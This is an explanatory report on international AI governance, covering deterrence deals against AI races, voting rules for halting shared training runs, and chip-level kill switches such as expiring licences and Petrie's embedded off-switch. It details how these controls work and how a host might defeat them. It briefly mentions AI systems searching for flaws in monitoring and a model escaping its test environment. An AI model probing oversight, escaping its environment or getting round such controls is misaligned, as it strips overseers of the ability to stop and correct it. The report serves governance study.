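All of this has to happen quickly, because if an intelligence explosion takes a day or two, an inspector who finds the evidence after four days is too late. The defector could meanwhile copy the weights and its new algorithms to a safe place, giving it a head start in rebuilding. It might also set millions of capable AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work, though it notes that the people who strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

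The defector could also fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few days, which might be long enough. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces far from the region where its data centres are. A third AI power would create a harder problem. If Europe put some of its data centres near China and others near the United States, the United States could not destroy all of them by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might instead be working with Europe.

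Forethought worries most about whether the injured side would act. The plan relies on that side being willing to destroy a cheat's data centres, but the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would deter this too. If China attacked, it would lose its own data centres, factories and robots in retaliation, by then most of its physical economy, and would probably hurt its chances in the race that followed.

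As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would give AI systems control of weapons in a plan meant to keep AI under human control.

Forethought itself leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and allow software to improve slowly. It argues that the world could easily add chips later if this went badly, whereas few governments would willingly destroy valuable chips. The drawbacks are that better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that getting more ability from the same chips may require models whose reasoning people cannot read.

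### A worked example

A simple example shows when the threat would deter cheating. Suppose states A and B have signed such a deal. The invented numbers below measure how well off each state would be, where 100 is its position while both keep the deal and 0 is losing everything.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 100 | 100 |
| A races and B lets it | 160 | 60 |
| Each destroys the other's compute | 40 | 40 |

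Let *d* be the probability that B discovers A's race in time and responds. Racing is then worth 160(1 − *d*) + 40*d* to A, or 160 − 120*d*. That is less than 100 only if *d* is greater than one half.

If B has an 80% chance of discovering the race and an 80% chance of acting on the discovery, *d* is 64%. Racing is worth about 83, so A keeps the deal. If B's chance of acting falls to 50%, *d* is 40%, racing is worth 112, and A races. Even with perfect monitoring, A keeps the deal only if B is more likely than not to act.

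But once A has begun to race, B gets 60 by letting it continue and only 40 by destroying the machines. If A knows this, it won't believe the threat. B needs another reason to act, such as a fear that the race will end with nobody in control of the AI. Suppose that outcome has probability *c* and is worth 0 to everyone. Letting A race is then worth 60(1 − *c*) to B, which is less than 40 if *c* is greater than one third.

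But if A shares B's fear, it has little reason to race. With *c* at one third, an unpunished race is worth only about 107 to A, and once *c* passes 37.5%, it is worth less than keeping the deal. The threat is therefore most useful when B fears the race and A doesn't. This fits Forethought's worry that the plan would depend on both countries staying convinced of the danger as presidents and public opinion changed.

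Now suppose B depends less on AI, and would still have 80 after mutual destruction while A fell to 40. B's threat becomes believable without any fear of catastrophe, because 80 is better than the 60 it would get by letting A race. But B's lower dependence may also tempt it to strike when A has done nothing wrong, because B would lose only 20 while A would lose 60. B will leave A alone if it cares only about its own prosperity, but it will strike if it sees A as an enemy and values each point of A's loss at more than a third of a point of its own prosperity.

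In an online discussion prompted by *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, the critic warned that China might calculate that its economy relied less on AI chips than the American one, trigger the destruction, and come out ahead. An American politician who foresaw this would oppose the deal, while Chinese leaders might refuse to let an unstable US president hold such power over them.

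The cold stores would partly discourage a Chinese first strike. After one, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half, and would be at a disadvantage if the race resumed. It would gain only if factories, power plants and other industries mattered more than compute afterward.

### The missing procedure for ordinary disputes

The critique mainly objects that Plan A provides a way to destroy compute but no agreed way to settle disagreements before they reach that point. It cites an example from the plan. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let a model pick up new skills after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally accepts a ban that applies to both countries. Under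 the plan, a practice generally becomes illegal when most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

The critic argues that treaties should limit this kind of power struggle, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system tries to do. Otherwise, the two countries would be agreeing to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic also doubts that they could agree on a procedure, because two members cannot break a tie between themselves and neither would want to give a third party the deciding vote.

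One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even without one, published research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that governments would be reluctant to sign without such a procedure, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. This answer is strong because two suspicious governments would still need a reason to enter the deal, even though it might well be better than a race once it existed.

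The critic later added that mutual destruction lacks a clear trigger. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and both sides know this, but the evidence of a dangerous AI advance might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. Under Plan A, an undeclared training run would be a fairly clear breach if inspectors found it, but the danger of a new method that a company had openly published would still be a matter of judgement, as in the 2031 dispute.

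The remaining objection that the author answered at length concerns privacy. To verify the deal, governments would be able to read much of what passes through the data centres. Plan A would exempt some consumer services from having their conversations stored, but only on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents (units based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). A further 100 million would carry a partial privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would carry none. The critic fears that this would let governments watch almost everything in a future where businesses and politicians do most of their work with AI.

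The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, which would have fewer AI companies and less public knowledge of how they trained their models. The author also usefully conceded that the plan could work with a much larger private share. But the critic had pointed out that nothing would force governments to honour the privacy rules. Citizens can't threaten to destroy their own government's data centres if it cheats, as a rival state can. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also defends the plan, describing it as chip regulation that would let each country know where the other's chips are. The critic mainly objects to monitoring what people do with the chips, which is much more intrusive than knowing where they are.

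### Many owners of the off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) includes steps short of destruction. It proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the compute for frontier AI into a few secure facilities and develop AI there under the members' supervision. Its early structure would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which took charge of those industries in six countries after the Second World War. A strong executive would run the organization, but the member governments and a parliament could restrain or dismiss that executive.

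The organisation could punish a minor violation by withdrawing access to its best models, a more serious one by withdrawing access to all its advanced models, and the worst by reducing the offender's access to compute in general. Stronger penalties would need more votes. Separately, a minority of member states could switch off compute remotely, even if the organisation objected. The strategy gives around 30% as an example but allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half.

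With ten members, three could stop the machines, whereas Bostrom's shared switch would need two-thirds of the participants. The lower threshold is meant to prevent a group of states from shielding a dangerous project, though it also increases the risk of a mistaken halt. Requiring three members would also reduce the danger of a first strike, because if the United States and China were two of the ten, neither could use the switch without persuading two others.

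The strategy then reopens that danger by letting individual states take military action. The facilities would be in remote places so that a state with missiles could destroy them without killing many people if the organisation fell into the wrong hands. The vote would therefore restrict a great power's use of the gentler way of stopping the work, but not its ability to attack.

Concentrating the compute would also make inspection easier, because inspectors can watch a few sites more closely than thousands. The strategy cites the Soviet Union as a warning, since it signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then employed about 40,000 people in a secret programme to make them. Western intelligence underestimated the programme's size by a factor of about ten until defectors revealed its scale. But governments would have to give up far more under this strategy than under Plan A, which would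 let the United States and China keep ownership of their data centres and decide what to run on them, within the agreed limits.

### Chips at home under common inspectors

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a less demanding draft agreement. Chips would stay in national facilities, and inspectors acting for all the parties would check how the owners used them. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. MIRI acknowledges that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but considers these drawbacks better than a race.

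Under this arrangement, no rival would have a switch to disable another's chips, so none could cripple another country's economy over a false alarm. The arrangement is weak if a state expels the inspectors, because that state would still have its chips on its own soil, protected by its own army, and the others would have to stop it from outside. If they resorted to sabotage, they would be back in the situation that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Plan A's foreign sites are meant to avoid this by determining in advance who would win such a fight.

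### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have an official channel for discussing AI, but published accounts of it describe nothing close to these plans. A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its "bilateral AI dialogue with China" to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Both steps would come well before an agreement to let either country disable the other's chips.

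China has also been pursuing a wider forum. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, from July 2026, cited a CNBC report that China's top diplomat had talked the month before about speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation. Such a body might give the two governments another place to negotiate, but countries can cooperate on AI in many ways that involve no control over chips.

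It is also unclear whether either country would want a deal like Plan A. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would, because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it. The critic of Plan A thinks China may not feel it is losing, since America leads by perhaps eight months in AI while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. The author who replied granted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but said it would strengthen America's.

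An American president who wanted the deal would face obstacles at home. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and spending, and courts would hear the owners' objections. The Senate would also have to approve a formal treaty, which is why Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, considers one a "non-starter".

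In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), an interview with Shapira, Harris instead expects an AI accident with a large death toll to bring Donald Trump and Xi together directly. Trump would then need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to verify this does not yet exist. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. If the accident happened before the equipment was ready, the two leaders would have to agree on a halt that neither could properly check.

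## Voting rules for starting, stopping and restarting a training run

States that share the power to halt a training run must decide how many of them have to agree to stop it. If the threshold is too low, one nervous or hostile member can stop safe work, and if it is too high, dangerous work continues while the members argue. The threshold often matters less than what the members know when they vote.

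### Four rules for nine members

If nine states share a cluster, the simplest rule lets any one of them stop a training run. This protects small and large members equally, but each has to trust the judgement and motives of the other eight.

A threshold rule, or k-of-n rule, lets any k of the n member states stop a training run together. Under a three-of-nine rule, no state can stop a run alone, but at least seven must refuse to stop it for the run to continue.

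A project can also weight votes by investment. This gives the most say to the members that would lose most from a needless halt, which appeals to funders. But a dangerous model could harm all nine countries alike, and the largest investor has the strongest motive to continue the run.

The fourth rule is unanimous start permission, under which no run begins, or continues past a review date, unless all nine members approve. This gives each member nearly the same power as a rule that lets any member halt a run, because one refusal is enough to stop the work. The difference is that a member's silence also stops the work, as it does with expiring permissions, whereas under the halt rule silence lets the run continue. More generally, if a run needs approval from m of n members, any n − m + 1 of them can block it, so three refusals stop a run that needs seven approvals out of nine.

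### Votes and vetoes over compute

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues sketched a system in which several parties, or one governing third party, would hold a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and for large jobs that use finished models. They would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on how anyone may use large amounts of compute. The chips could be built to start a workload only after every party had signed it cryptographically. Within one country, the parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they would need incentives to judge the risks accurately. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme situations would justify it.

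Sastry and colleagues expect that giving several parties a veto would make it harder for one actor to impose huge risks on everyone else. But it would also give each of those parties enormous power, because any one of them could block an advance that all the others wanted. They point out that well-meant rules giving many groups a veto have sometimes blocked progress towards the rules' own goals. States could also use a veto to bargain. A member with no safety concerns could withhold its approval until the others gave it more machine time or a trade concession.

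*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues for vetoes, drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. It argues that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain determined actors, while binding authority with automatic penalties has had partial success. The institutions in these examples veto particular steps, such as enriching uranium, without forbidding anyone to study the subject. The examples support making a halt legally binding. They do not support giving every member a veto, since an ethics board decides as a body and one member's objection does not normally stop an experiment.

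Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider vetoes over updates to the rules that a security device on each AI chip would enforce. In their basic design, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign each update, and smaller states could share one signature. Any member can therefore block a new restriction, so the rules can only be as strict as the member least worried about risk will accept. If training runs need unanimous consent instead, the most worried member decides whether a run goes ahead. Members should find out what happens when there is no agreement before they demand a veto, because unanimity favours that outcome.

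Aarne and Petrie would also consider letting any major party block the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity and should have the consent of all the major parties. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for AI research. Chips already serving critical systems could fall back on a fixed set of permitted uses, so a dispute over the next training run would not shut them down.

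### The unilateralist's curse

Giving many members a veto tends to produce too many halts, even if nobody abuses it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that this would be unwise, but the twentieth disagrees and does it anyway. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. A veto likewise lets the member most in favour of halting impose its view on the rest.

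In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%, and the probability that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine.

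The same problem occurs in reverse when any one agent can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can by vetoing a resolution. If nine members of a cluster can each stop a run, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will be alarmed enough to halt a run with a true value of +1.

Sastry and colleagues also cite the unilateralist's curse as an argument for joint control. If nine states have separate clusters, the most reckless of them can launch a dangerous run. Pooling the machines and requiring consent prevents this on the shared cluster, but if any member can stop a run alone, the most fearful member decides whether it continues. That is probably the lesser evil when the members can easily undo a halt. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for reversible actions, though it can still waste resources and lead parties to repeatedly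 undo each other's actions.

In principle, careful members could correct for the curse themselves. A member that wants to halt a run should suppose that it is the only one. The other eight would then have considered the same run and reached the opposite conclusion, which is a reason to think better of the run. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents who can each act alone should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be at least 0.54, instead of zero, and that four agents should require at least 1. By the same reasoning, four members who can each stop a run should do so only if they estimate the run's value to be below −1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects all agents, regardless of how they reason.

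Few governments will do this calculation during a crisis, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people generally can. They also suggest a more practical remedy, a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate rather than the extremes. In their five-agent model, majority voting did almost as well as knowing the true value.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the model but argues that the curse is often manageable in practice, because states exchange information and estimates during long negotiations. It makes exceptions for unlikely catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and treats future AI as an example of all three. The members of an AI cluster therefore cannot count on existing institutions to correct a bad voting rule. Members may also have selfish reasons to halt a training run, which the model leaves out.

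### How often each rule would fail

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much the threshold matters. Suppose nine members review a training run. If the run is safe, each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If it is dangerous, each has a 70% chance of recognising the danger. For now, assume that they judge independently.

If any one of the nine members can halt the run, a safe run continues only if none of them raises a false alarm. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per member, the probability of a needless halt is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. A dangerous run continues only if all nine miss the danger. With a 30% chance of missing it per member, that probability is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. If halting requires more votes, the binomial formula gives the probability that enough members raise the alarm.

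| Members needed to halt | Needless halts, per review of a safe run | Real dangers missed, per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 5 | Almost none | 10% |
| 6 | Almost none | 27% |
| 9 | Almost none | 96% |

The first row also describes a rule that requires unanimous permission to start a run, since one refusal blocks it. If nine countries held the keys, the row for six would describe the optional kill switch in Bostrom's investment plan, and that threshold would make the switch a poor safety device.

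Requiring three members instead of one to call a halt makes needless halts about 270 times rarer, while the members still catch more than 99% of real dangers. Over a run with twelve weekly reviews, and errors that are independent from week to week, the one-member rule has an 89% chance of causing at least one needless halt, against 0.7% for three-of-nine. Repeated reviews also help rules with high thresholds. Under six-of-nine, members who miss a danger in the first week may catch it in the second, though harm may occur in the meantime. They miss only 7% of dangers in both weeks.

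False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. If one review in a hundred concerns a dangerous run, only about 6% of halts under the one-member rule would be justified, compared with 94% under the three-of-nine rule.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless halt. Again assuming that one run in a hundred is dangerous, three-of-nine is best if a missed danger is about 3 to 320 times as bad. Two-of-nine is best from about 320 to 37,000 times, and the one-member rule is best above that. A government that fears losing a few months' advantage to a rival should therefore prefer a higher threshold than one that fears human extinction. If members disagree about how much worse a missed danger is, better statistics will not resolve their disagreement over the rule.

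### When the members share their intelligence

Governments rarely judge independently. Five of the nine founders in the Intelsat for AGI plan, for example, are the Five Eyes countries. Suppose these five rely on one assessment and always vote together, while the other four judge separately. In the most extreme case, all nine rely on a single report, perhaps from the operator. Each cell in the table gives the rate of needless halts, followed by the rate of missed dangers.

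| Members needed to halt | All nine independent | Five share one assessment | All nine share one assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% / 0.002% | 9.6% / 0.2% | 2% / 30% |
| 3 | 0.06% / 0.4% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 30% |
| 6 | Almost none / 27% | 0.2% / 31% | 2% / 30% |

If all nine members depend on one report, the threshold makes no difference, because they will all vote the same way. A rule that lets any three of the nine stop a run works badly even when only five members share an assessment. One mistake in that assessment is enough to halt a safe run, and if it misses a real danger, three of the other four members must notice the danger to stop the run.

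The members could require the votes for a halt to come from states that don't rely on the same assessment, or they could pay for two or three inspection teams that report separately. Either would probably help more than a long negotiation over whether the threshold should be three votes or four.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI shows that a two-thirds rule may do little to restrain the largest investor. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders together 15%, and countries in good standing 10%, leaving 23% for sale. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, with each founder counting equally.

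At first, only the founders vote, and the United States has 52 of 67 votes (78%), enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. If the 10 reserved shares also carry votes, it has 52 of 77, still just over two-thirds. It would need a partner only if more than 78 shares carried votes, which might never happen because many of the 23 shares for sale could go to companies and individuals, who have no votes. Even if all 100 shares carried votes, the United States would need fewer than 15 more.

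The real restraint on the United States would be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agree to a major decision. The United States therefore needs five allies, and any four allies can block the decision. Without the United States, the eight allies cannot pass a major decision or even an ordinary one, because they and all the other shareholders together would have at most 48 of the 100 votes.

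MacAskill's draft treaty omits this second test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including releasing a model's weights, enforcing the organisation's agreements and amending the treaty. If allies signed this draft, the United States could initially amend the treaty alone. MacAskill may have meant to include the second test, since the rest of his note includes it, but the allies would need to insist on it.

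Restarting a halted run is not a major decision in either version. The United States could therefore apparently vote alone to resume a run that four allies had stopped, though whether the run actually resumed would depend on how engineers had built the kill switches. MacAskill defends the American majority in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* by assuming that the United States is essential and would not accept less influence. He may be right, but the allies could accept the 52% American share and ask for a rule that any three of the nine founders could halt a run.

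### What a charter needs besides a threshold

A vote to halt a training run has little value if nobody knows when members may call one or what happens afterwards. American lawmakers are running into the same problem with domestic kill switches. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

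Stopping a run may be harder legally than technically. For *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the missing element in four out of five of these cases was legal rather than technical. Perez also finds that some existing AI laws and frameworks let only the organisation that runs a system decide whether to halt it. These incidents did not involve clusters owned by several states, where the authority to stop would presumably be even less clear.

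A charter should list the grounds for halting a training run as events that outsiders can check, such as a failed safety test, an undeclared workload, a model that escapes its test environment or the expulsion of inspectors. A vague ground such as "unacceptable risk" could let a member use a halt to punish a trade rival. But no list will cover every danger, so the charter could also allow a halt on other grounds but require more votes for it.

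Voters also need evidence. In the example above, each member recognises a real danger 70% of the time. If poor reporting reduced this to 40%, a three-of-nine rule would miss 23% of dangers instead of 0.4%. Sastry and colleagues agree that voters must know the relevant features of a run, but warn that some details are commercially or personally sensitive. The charter therefore has to specify which test results and records the operator must hand over, and how soon. It should also require a member that calls for a halt to show its reasons. If a state refuses to do so to protect a spy, the others could allow it a short halt but not a long one.

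**Time limits and restarting.** A halt needs an expiry date, or the members who called it can demand concessions for lifting it. Permissions that expire create the same danger. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the chips lock when their current rules run out, after perhaps three months, so a member could demand concessions by refusing to sign the next set. They would let a majority extend the old rules, but with only three approvers, two could still act together against the third. A few members might also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for their own data centres, which is easier if an extension needs few signatures.

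The conditions for restarting are harder to write. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests lifting its restrictions once research on making AI behave as intended has a record of success over several years and experts agree that the methods work. It also mentions strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project. These are sensible goals for a worldwide ban that could last for decades, but members of a shared cluster could argue for years about whether they had met them, so they need something closer to a checklist for each halt.

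In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines for resuming the research. The scientists had a common question and a meeting at which to answer it, but they were not rival governments with billions of dollars at stake.

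A cluster could copy this with a two-stage rule. Any three of nine members could stop a run for 14 days, and five would have to vote to extend the halt. If each member had a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and learned nothing more during the halt, the vote to extend it would fail for about 10% of real dangers. If their investigation raised each member's chance to 90%, the vote would fail for less than 0.1%. The second vote is therefore safe only if inspectors can examine the stopped run. Requiring all nine members to approve a restart would give each of them the veto that the three-vote threshold was meant to avoid.

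If a $6.6 billion training run, the "bridge powers" estimate for 2028, took 90 days and most of the costs continued during a halt, each lost day would cost roughly $73 million. Charging the members who called a halt would discourage frivolous ones, but it would also deter New Zealand far more than the United States. If halts were free to call, a hostile member could do a great deal of damage. A common fund could cover halts called in good faith, with a penalty for members that invented or concealed evidence.

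Someone must then decide whether a member acted in good faith. A main criticism of Plan A was that it lacked an agreed procedure for disputes. A cluster would need a fast procedure, because a court that takes a year would rule long after a 14-day halt had ended. A standing panel of technical and legal experts could rule within ten days on whether the grounds for the halt existed. The machines should stay off while the panel deliberates, because members can compensate each other for lost time but may be unable to reverse the effects of a dangerous run.

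If four of nine members leave and a halt still needs six votes, the remaining five can never stop a run. If every run needs all nine signatures, a state that leaves and keeps its key can permanently block the others. The charter should therefore require that thresholds be recalculated and the departing member's key be cancelled, but only after a notice period, so that the remaining members can check what it is taking with it.

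Aarne and Petrie think rules built into the chips would usefully slow a departure, because a state could not change them alone. It would have to start making unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. A fixed date for renegotiation might also make members less eager to leave. MacAskill's draft treaty provides for one by replacing its temporary arrangements with permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

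## How a halt order stops the machines

After the members of a shared cluster vote to halt a training run, someone still has to stop the chips. This is easy if the operator cooperates, but much harder if the host state objects to the halt, because its police guard the building and its laws bind the staff.

### Five places to stop a run

The mildest method uses the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. An engineer cancels the job, the scheduler saves a checkpoint (a partly trained copy of the model), and the chips go idle within minutes. The project loses almost nothing and can resume from the checkpoint. But the host state can order the engineer to ignore the halt order or to restart the job later.

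The next layer is the network. Chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so cutting the connections between them stops the run within seconds, although each chip can still do small jobs alone. With ordinary equipment, the host could reconnect them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version that is harder to reverse. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, and a security processor beside each chip sends the list to an outside authority for approval, perhaps for a limited time. Only approved chips receive the keys for decrypting one another's data. If the participants ran that authority and refused to renew an approval, the host would be left with thousands of separate chips that could not work as a cluster. Encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between neighbouring chips would use roughly 3% of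 an Nvidia H100's computing power.

Opening the circuit breakers stops the machines almost at once if somebody also disconnects the batteries and backup generators. The run loses any work since the last checkpoint, and a sudden cut can damage equipment, but the operator can usually restart it. Turning off the cooling is slower and riskier. A chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so without coolant it soon overheats, and its protective circuits slow it down or shut it off. The host controls both the power and the cooling. A partner could cut the electricity only if the site drew power from the partner's grid, and even then generators might keep the machines running.

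The chip itself enforces a licence, which is a signed permission to run, and stops working when the licence expires. The operator doesn't have to do anything, and the participants can restart the chip by signing a new licence. The host would have to defeat the hardware's licence check to keep the machines running without one.

The last resort is to destroy the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists three methods, all meant as a response to tampering. Capacitors could send an excessive voltage through the chip, which might work as an addition to existing designs. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could disable the chip from within, but only if its designers had built them in. Nanothermite, which burns with intense heat, could destroy critical parts, though this is more experimental. In each case, sensors in a sealed enclosure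 would trigger the damage when somebody tried to break in. Participants who voted to destroy the chips would instead need to send a signal, which the host could try to block.

| Layer | Who must act | Time to take effect | Reversible? | Could the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Operator's staff | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Network, ordinary | Operator's staff | Seconds | Yes | Yes |
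| Network, encrypted | Participants withhold approval | When the current approval ends | Yes | Only by defeating the security hardware |
| Power | Site staff or the electricity supplier | Seconds, if backup power is also off | Usually | Yes, unless a partner controls all the supply |
| Cooling | Site staff | Probably minutes | Usually, with some risk of damage | Yes |
| Chip licence | Participants withhold signatures | Hours to days | Yes | Only by defeating the chip's security |
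| Destruction after tampering | Nobody; sensors trigger it | Almost at once | No | It can avoid tampering |

None of these methods affects copies of the model that somebody has already stored elsewhere.

### Signals and licences

A halt order sent to the scheduler, the network staff or the power plant works only if it arrives, so the host can block it by cutting the partners' communications. If the chips instead need a licence that the partners must keep renewing, cutting communications would stop the chips when the current licence expires.

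Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that AI chips need one because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

A shared cluster could use both signals and licences. On receiving a halt order, the operator would normally use the scheduler to save a checkpoint and stop the run within minutes. If the operator refused, the participants would stop renewing the licences, and the run would end when the current ones expired. The length of the licence would determine how much work the cluster could still do after a refusal.

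### Petrie's embedded off-switch

A single lock on a chip gives an attacker a single thing to break. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block would check for permission separately and control some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's "usage allowance" is zero, so the operation it controls does not work.
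2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, a secret that stays outside the chip.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

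The random number prevents the owner from saving a valid licence and using it again. Each request contains a new 128-bit number, and a licence issued for an old number will not match it. Even after trillions of licences, the chance that the next number repeats an earlier one is less than one in a trillion trillion. The owner also cannot forge a licence by extracting the key stored on the chip, because it is a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

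An attacker normally needs to find only one flaw. With thousands of blocks on each chip, the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control, then do the same on thousands of other chips. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Some blocks could use different cryptography, or none, in case a mathematical advance broke the main method.

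Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, participants who withhold licences know the most work the chips can still do, however fast the host runs them. But they don't know when that work will end, since the host could save some of the allowance for later. A power cut resets the allowance to zero, so even after a brief one the chips need a new licence before they can restart.

Petrie designed the switch mainly to resist a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend. The more ambitious aim is to resist a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them, such as a host that has expelled its partners. The paper reports no prototype or simulation, so the design's strength against such a state is still a matter of argument.

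### How long a licence should last

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. In a day of 86,400 seconds it does

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days. The table gives the most work the cluster could do after the participants signed their last licence.

| Licence length | Work without new approval (FLOP) | Share of a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
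|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.014% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.35% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 31% |

One-day licences therefore give the participants close control over a run of this size. With a million chips, though, each day would complete 3.5% of the run. Even 0.35% may be enough to finish a run that is nearly done.

The limit also looks less restrictive for smaller training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above an agreed size, and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. The example cluster would reach that in about three days, so a host with a new seven-day licence could start and finish such a run before the licence expired.

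If chips need a new licence every hour, any failure lasting longer than that will stop them. On the earlier estimate of $73 million for each lost day of a $6.6 billion run, a weekend without communications would cost about $146 million. The participants could instead issue three-day licences and renew them daily. The cluster could then keep running through a two-day failure, while unapproved work would stay below about 1% of the run. Anyone worried about accidents would have little reason to object to that much slack, but a rival who expected the host to cheat near the end of a run might still insist on one-day licences.

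In the Compute Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues combine technical limits on chips, including licences that work offline, with a registry of chips and controls on production and export. They compare these measures to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. The comparison also applies to a shared cluster, since stopping its chips achieves little if the host has an unregistered data centre elsewhere.

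### Signatures from several states

A licence gives joint control only if no participant can issue it alone. With multi-party signatures, each state signs with a private key that it does not have to share, and the chip stores all the public keys. The chip checks each signature on a licence and accepts the licence only if enough are valid under the voting rule the members have chosen.

Several states can approve changes to the rules in the same way. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate security processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could block it, encrypt it or count the work done. The guarantees, abbreviated FlexHEG, are flexible because the processor runs replaceable software, so its owners would not have to choose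 every rule before the factory made the chips.

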